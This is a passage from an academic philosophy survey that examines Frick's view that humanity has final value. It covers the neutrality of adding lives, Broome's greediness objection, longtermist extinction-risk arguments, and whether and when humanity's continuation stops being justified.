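Aaron (2023) also attempts a joint solution, in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*. He proposes that there are moral reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but none to promote what is good for them. He counts unfulfilled potential as bad, and measures it by how well human lives can go. Someone who dies happy at thirty has missed more of that potential than someone who dies happy at seventy, so there is reason to create the second person rather than the first. The theory is simpler than Frick's, but it is a worse starting point for anyone who wants humanity to last. Aaron allows that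 some potential may go unfulfilled in every life. If so, there is always a reason against creating a person, and the joys of her life never count in favour of it.

### What "neutral" could mean

The claims so far have been about reasons, but the Argument from Additional Lives begins with a claim about value, which Frick also needs to deny. Broome calls this denial the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. The levels of well-being at which this is true form the neutral range. Some people give the range an upper limit, so that adding an extraordinarily good life would improve the world. Frick mostly defends the version without an upper limit.

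"Neutral" cannot mean that the world with the extra person is exactly as good as the world without her. Consider three outcomes:

- R = (5, 3, 5, Ω)
- S = (5, 3, 5, 3)
- T = (5, 3, 5, 5)

T is better than S, because the same four people exist in both, and in T one of them is better off and nobody is worse off. So S and T can't both be exactly as good as R. A defender of neutrality therefore has to say that R is incommensurate with both S and T, meaning that it is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as either of them. The same idea removes the apparent contradiction in the non-identity case, because a world in which the woman has no child can be incommensurate with both P and Q even though Q is better than P.

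Broome's main objection is that neutrality of this kind is "greedy". His argument and Frick's reply use four outcomes:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | Ω |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Going from A to C makes the third person worse off, which is bad, and adds a fourth person, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad change combined with a neutral one should be bad overall, so C should be worse than A. But C is better than B, because the fourth person gains three units while the third loses only one, and well-being is more equally spread. If C is worse than A and B is worse than C, then B is worse than A. Yet the only difference between A and B is that B has an extra person with a life worth living, and adding that person was supposed to be neutral.

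To keep the intuition of neutrality, then, one has to deny that C is worse than A. That would mean adding the fourth person cancels out the harm to the third. Broome finds this unacceptable, because something neutral should not be able to cancel out something bad.

Frick replies that Broome's requirement conflicts with impartiality between people. In D, the second person has two more units than in A and the third has one less, which is an improvement overall. D also adds a fourth person, which is neutral. If a good change together with a neutral one must be good, D is better than A. By similar reasoning, C is worse than A. But C and D contain the same levels of well-being, with the second and fourth people swapped. Anyone who is impartial between people should therefore regard C and D as equally good, and they cannot be if one is better than A and the other is worse.

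This shows that someone who believes in a neutral range should not accept Broome's requirement. It doesn't show that the requirement is false, because the conflict arises only if adding a person at level 2 and adding one at level 4 are both neutral. Broome can keep the requirement and impartiality by giving up the neutral range. On the total view, for instance, C and D are both better than A, so the conflict doesn't arise.

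Frick can add that greediness is common wherever two things are incommensurate, because a small loss to one often doesn't make it worse than the other. Suppose a painter and a musician are not exactly equal as artists, but neither is better. If the painter were slightly less gifted, she would not automatically become the worse artist.

This makes greediness less mysterious, but it has a practical drawback. If adding people is neutral in the greedy sense, a policy that harms existing people but also changes how many people there will be may not make the world worse overall. So we can misjudge the value of a crash barrier if we leave out the descendants of the people it saves.

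Greediness also fits awkwardly with Frick's view of reasons. If someone can choose only between A and C, the third person's loss is a reason against C, and on Frick's view the fourth person's happiness is no reason for it. The chooser should therefore pick A, even though C is supposed not to be worse. In his dissertation, Frick argues that which outcomes are better depends on what people have reason to choose, which suggests that C would be worse. He also challenges a version of the principle that the comparison between two options never depends on what other options are available. He might therefore be able to say that C is worse than A when they are the only options, but not when B is also available. The ranking of A, B and C would then depend on which of them were available.

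## How much does a long future matter on Frick's view?

If extra happy lives do not make the world better, the case for a long future rests mostly on humanity's final value. Frick never says how strong a reason that is, beyond calling it weighty but defeasible in his dissertation, meaning that other considerations can defeat it. He doesn't say how much a generation should spend on asteroid defences, or whether people would have to have children they did not want if birth rates collapsed.

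Frick's contractualism suggests that compelling people to have children for humanity's sake would be much harder to justify than milder measures. Like the ban on procreation that he argues against, compulsory parenthood would burden people heavily, and the unborn would have no complaint about never being created. A government could perhaps encourage births, or tax people to pay for asteroid searches, much as governments already spend money on rare species.

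The comparison with works of art may not support much sacrifice either. In *A good exit*, Handfield imagines that a meteorite will unavoidably wipe out humanity. The contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive for some time afterwards, but only if one person suffers a brief, intense pain, like a hard kick in the shins. He finds it extremely difficult to believe that saving the paintings would be worth even that. Someone who agrees may still think humanity is worth far more, since a surviving humanity includes people who can appreciate art, while nobody would be left to look at the paintings. But the example is a reason not to assume that anything with final value is worth large sacrifices.

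### When the reason gives out

Frick says that the reason to ensure humanity's survival has limits. His example in the article is a nuclear war that leaves the Earth so bleak that the next generations would have lives not worth living. The reason would then presumably be "outweighed or cancelled", as Fanciullo quotes him.

Outweighing a reason is different from cancelling it. If a woman misses a lunch because of a medical emergency, the emergency outweighs her promise, but the promise still counts for something and she owes her friend an apology. If the friend calls off the lunch, the promise no longer counts. Similarly, if misery merely outweighs the reason to preserve humanity, a strong enough reason might justify creating some miserable people, but if misery cancels that reason, there is nothing left to weigh against the misery.

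Frick also wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", not just to survive in grim conditions. He says this when discussing the best size for a population. On his view, population size matters only through its effects on survival and flourishing. Too large a population might exhaust the soil, for example. It is less clear what he thinks about a humanity whose members all have lives barely worth living, since they would be neither flourishing nor miserable.

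### A longer history or a larger one

An invented example, which is not Frick's, shows how his view differs from the total view. Everyone in these three futures is equally happy:

| Future | People per generation | Generations | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 billion | 1,000 | 10 trillion |
| Crowded | 20 billion | 500 | 10 trillion |
| Short | 10 billion | 500 | 5 trillion |

On the total view, Long and Crowded are equally good, and both are better than Short because they contain twice as many happy lives. Frick's reason favours Long because humanity survives for twice as many generations in it as in Short or Crowded. Other things equal, it doesn't favour either of those two over the other.

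Handfield compares two similar histories. In one, a population about the size of New York's dies out quickly. In the other, a population about the size of Swindon's, a much smaller English town, lasts far longer. Every life in one history has an equally good counterpart in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either, and concludes that longevity has no intrinsic value for a species.

Frick could accept this as a comparison of two complete histories from the outside. He does not want humanity spread over as much time as possible, and his reason applies only to people who are already part of a history and can help it continue. Handfield's New Yorkers would have reason to try to avoid their early end, even if their history as a whole was no worse than Swindon's.

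It is harder to say whether they would have more reason to secure a thousand further generations than five hundred. Frick wants humanity to survive "for as long as possible", so he presumably prefers the thousand, but the reason need not be twice as strong. A conservator would rather preserve a painting for five hundred years than for fifty, without necessarily thinking the longer period ten times as important. But the reason can't be only to hand humanity on to the next generation, because Frick uses it to justify guarding against asteroids that may be thousands of years away.

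Perhaps the reason to ensure humanity's survival grows stronger with the number of further generations that people can secure, but levels off. Suppose its strength is *T*/(*T* + 500) of some maximum, where *T* is that number. Five hundred generations would give the reason half its maximum strength, a thousand two-thirds, and a million almost all. Frick offers no formula, and many would fit what he says, including one on which the strength keeps growing in proportion to *T*.

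### Multiplying by future lives

Longtermists, who think effects on the far future are a leading moral priority now, often multiply a small reduction in the risk of extinction by a vast number of future lives. If extinction would prevent the 10 trillion lives in Long, reducing its probability by one in a million adds 10 million lives on average.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, set out the assumptions behind such arguments. One is that social value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, whenever they occur. Another is that the vast majority of lives will be in the far future and can be expected to be good. The total view implies the first assumption. Alexandrie and Eden note that some other theories, such as average utilitarianism, have similar implications in practice if a large enough population is unaffected by anyone's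 choices. But anyone who thinks extra happy lives add no value has to reject the first assumption.

On Frick's view, then, the 10 million extra lives are not a reason to reduce the risk. The remaining reasons are a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chances and the interests of the people who would die in the catastrophe. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction could still mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, so even fairly small reductions in risk might be highly cost-effective. A one-in-a-million reduction would prevent 7,600 of those deaths on average. That may be well worth paying for, but it would no longer be vastly better than every other use of the money.

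Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between these two was greater than the difference between the first and no catastrophe, because only extinction prevents all later generations. Frick can agree that the survival of the last one per cent has special importance, since humanity ends only if they die too. But he never measures how strong our reason to ensure humanity's survival is, so his view leaves open whether humanity's end would matter more than the deaths of the other 99 per cent.

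Alexandrie and Eden accept the longtermists' ethics but dispute the usual assumption that the population would recover from any catastrophe short of extinction. Suppose a disaster kills half of all people and destroys half of the world's factories, land and other resources. The survivors have as much per person as before, so in standard economic models they have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population stays at half the size it would otherwise have been. Alexandrie, summarising the version published in 2025, concludes that nothing in these models guarantees a recovery.

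To compare catastrophes, Alexandrie and Eden divide the share of all present and future lives lost by the share of present lives lost. This ratio is 1 both for extinction (1/1) and for a permanent halving of the population (0.5/0.5). If governments already split their spending on different risks in the best way for people alive today, as Alexandrie and Eden assume, equal ratios mean that an extra dollar spent on either risk does the same amount of good in the long run.

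Frick would treat the two catastrophes differently. The second would be terrible because half the population would die, but a humanity that stayed half as large and flourished would keep its final value. He can therefore regard extinction as uniquely bad without assuming that the population would recover from every other catastrophe. But his view does not draw on the enormous numbers of future lives that make longtermist arguments so powerful.

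### Miserable lives

A harder problem is that misery still counts against creating people. If one life in a thousand is miserable, Long contains 10 billion miserable lives, more than the number of people alive today, and the happiness of the other people is no reason to create them. Mogensen discusses a similar argument by Nils Holtug, in which the last few people on Earth must decide whether to have children. Some of their billions of descendants would surely be miserable, so it seems better to let humanity die out.

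In his dissertation, Frick first answers a version of the argument that concerns single lives. Every life contains some pain, which seems to count against creating it. If its joys never count in favour, the balance is always against having a child. Frick compares the choice to that of a tennis professional who could play an amateur for charity. Winning would bring him no glory, and losing would embarrass him. He is bound to lose some points, but that is no reason to refuse if he is sure to win the match. In the same way, the good things in a person's life can cancel the bad without being a reason to create her. Her parents can then act on their own reasons for wanting a child, such as the joy and meaning they expect from family life.

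One person's happiness does not make up for another's misery like this, so Frick deals separately with the risk of creating someone whose whole life is miserable. If the child could have existed without the condition that ruins its life, its parents can say that they took a gamble that was likely to benefit it. But some conditions are inseparable from a child's identity. Suppose one sperm in a thousand would produce a miserable child. The parents could not tell that child that it had a 999 in 1,000 chance of a good life, because any life it had would have been miserable, and the other 999 sperm would have produced somebody else.

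Frick replies that we also impose risks on existing people who have nothing to gain from them. For example, a falling aeroplane could kill a man who never flies. Scanlon thinks such risks can be permissible if people take enough care. Frick thinks the same reasoning covers procreation, so he discounts the wretched child's complaint by its improbability.

This justifies ordinary couples in having children better than it justifies a very long future. Over trillions of births, many people will almost certainly be miserable, even though the chance was tiny for each possible person. Frick can reply that complaints do not add up across people, so it is as permissible for the thousandth generation to have children as for the first. But that would show only that continuing humanity is permissible, and he also thinks people have weighty reason to continue it.

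If the number of miserable lives does affect the balance of reasons, then the length of humanity's future matters too, because with a constant share of misery, a future twice as long contains twice as many miserable lives. If the reason to preserve humanity levels off as the future gets longer, the reasons against a long enough future will outweigh it. The reason to preserve humanity may avoid being outweighed if it keeps growing in proportion to duration, but then Frick comes close to treating humanity's duration as something to maximise.

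Mogensen defends the asymmetry differently, by comparing the value of outcomes. Holtug's argument assumes that a bad change combined with a neutral one must be bad overall, which believers in neutrality already have reason to deny. Mogensen gives an example with three possible people, where Ω again means that someone never exists:

- E = (5, Ω, Ω)
- F = (5, 1, 1)
- G = (5, −1, 5)

G is plausibly better than F, because the second person loses two units of well-being and the third gains four. So if E were better than G, it would also be better than F. But F only adds two happy people to E, so neutrality implies that E is not better than F. E is therefore not better than G, even though G contains a miserable life. Someone who thinks that the third person's gain cannot make up for the second person's misery will deny that G is better than F.

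Unfortunately for Frick, neutral additions can also cancel out improvements:

- H = (5, Ω)
- L = (6, 1)
- M = (5, 5)

M is not better than H, since it only adds a happy person. M is better than L, because it has more well-being and spreads it more equally. If L were better than H, M would have to be better than H too. So L is not better than H, even though the first person is happier in L and the other change is supposed to be neutral. Mogensen warns that neutral additions might cancel out the good of humanity's survival in the same way, so that extinction would be no worse than a long and happy future.

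Frick could reply that people can have reason to preserve humanity even if doing so doesn't make the outcome better. But then the reasons against creating miserable people matter again, and Mogensen's defence does not address them. Frick has also changed his mind about neutrality. According to Mogensen, Frick held in 2022 that (5, Ω) is better than (4, 4) when those are the only options. If adding a happy person doesn't cancel out a small loss in that choice, it is unclear why adding happy people should cancel out misery when the only options are survival and extinction.

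Mogensen also doubts that final value can be decisive when the future would contain more suffering than happiness. He thinks so much suffering would be strong evidence that humanity fails his test of being valuable on the whole. This is persuasive if human cruelty causes the suffering. It is less persuasive if a volcanic winter does, since bad luck does not make humanity less valuable, just as a famine doesn't make its victims' language less valuable.

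### One life at a time

Fanciullo argues that there is no principled way to say how much misery humanity's final value can outweigh. He imagines two futures in which humanity continues indefinitely. Every life falls just short of being worth living in the first, and is barely worth living in the second. He expects Frick to think the first worse than extinction and the second better. He then turns one future into the other, one life at a time, and compares each version with extinction.

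If only well-being matters, survival is better than extinction whenever total well-being is above zero. If humanity's existence has additional value, Fanciullo sees three main possibilities:

1. Survival is worse than extinction as soon as the total is negative. The additional value then makes a difference only when the total is exactly zero, so it hardly matters.
2. Survival is still better than extinction when the total is slightly negative. At some point, one more bad life must change this, but it seems arbitrary to pick any particular point.
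3. Survival and extinction are incommensurate when the total is slightly negative, as the genius of Einstein and that of Bach might be. There must still be a point at which survival becomes worse, and choosing it seems just as arbitrary.

Fanciullo admits that this does not prove such views false, because there might be a fact about where the change comes even if nobody can find it. But he thinks the difficulty is a reason to prefer the view that only well-being matters.

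Fanciullo's argument does not quite fit Frick's position. He reads Frick as adding humanity's final value to the goodness of future lives, but Frick denies that the happiness of extra lives adds any goodness. A total of zero therefore has no special importance on Frick's view. If half of the lives are barely miserable and half barely happy, the miserable ones count against continuing and the happy ones do not count for it.

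Frick could also accept a version of the first possibility, on which the reason to preserve humanity disappears if future lives are bad enough on the whole. The reason could still be strong. Where it applied, it would be the main reason to continue, since the happiness of future lives would not be a reason. It would also favour Long over Crowded, two futures that are equally good if only total well-being matters. We would miss this difference if we compared each future only with extinction.

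Still, the argument works if we restate it in terms of reasons. Somewhere in Fanciullo's sequence, people must stop having more reason to preserve humanity than to let it end, and Frick gives us no way to locate that point. But this difficulty is common when we weigh unlike things. Nobody can say exactly how many hours of drudgery saving a dying language is worth. A similar difficulty arises even if only well-being matters. If we add pain to a barely worthwhile life one second at a time, it is hard to say which second makes the life no longer worth living.

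### When humanity should end

Handfield argues that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species. The sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years, and the Earth will be too hot for life long before that. People who had moved to other stars would face the same problem later, and in the end there would not be enough usable energy anywhere. At some point, every further generation could expect only wretched lives. He assumes that it is better for a population not to exist if everyone in it would be badly enough off, and he thinks both optimists and pessimists about extra lives accept this.

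Handfield expects the last generations to have strong reasons to continue. In his model, the well-being of generation *i* is *w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*), where *n* is the total number of generations. *p*ᵢ covers the goods that the generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) covers what it gains when later generations carry on its projects. People can increase *s*ᵢ(*n*) by having children, even if their children's lives will be dreadful. Handfield calls the resulting conflict tragic, and he suspects that people's attachment to their projects will make it hard for them to see that it is time to stop.

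He adds that the kind of reason Cohen gives for keeping what is valuable would not prevent this. That reason should not become much stronger over time, while the reasons to end the species will, so they will eventually outweigh it. Frick can accept this, because he already thinks that enough misery would defeat the reason to preserve humanity. His phrase "for as long as possible" must then mean for as long as people can have decent lives.

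Frick and Handfield would probably disagree about when humanity should stop. Handfield argues on the assumption that happy lives can make the world better, so ten or twenty terrible generations might be worth enduring if later ones flourished. For that reason, he does not think that climate change or nuclear war would necessarily justify ending the species. Frick cannot treat the happiness of later generations as compensation for the misery of earlier ones. After the nuclear war he imagines, only the final value of a humanity that might one day recover could justify going on, and he thinks the misery of the next generations would presumably defeat even that. On his view, the time to stop could therefore come billions of years sooner than on Handfield's, even if a long and happy future would follow the disaster.
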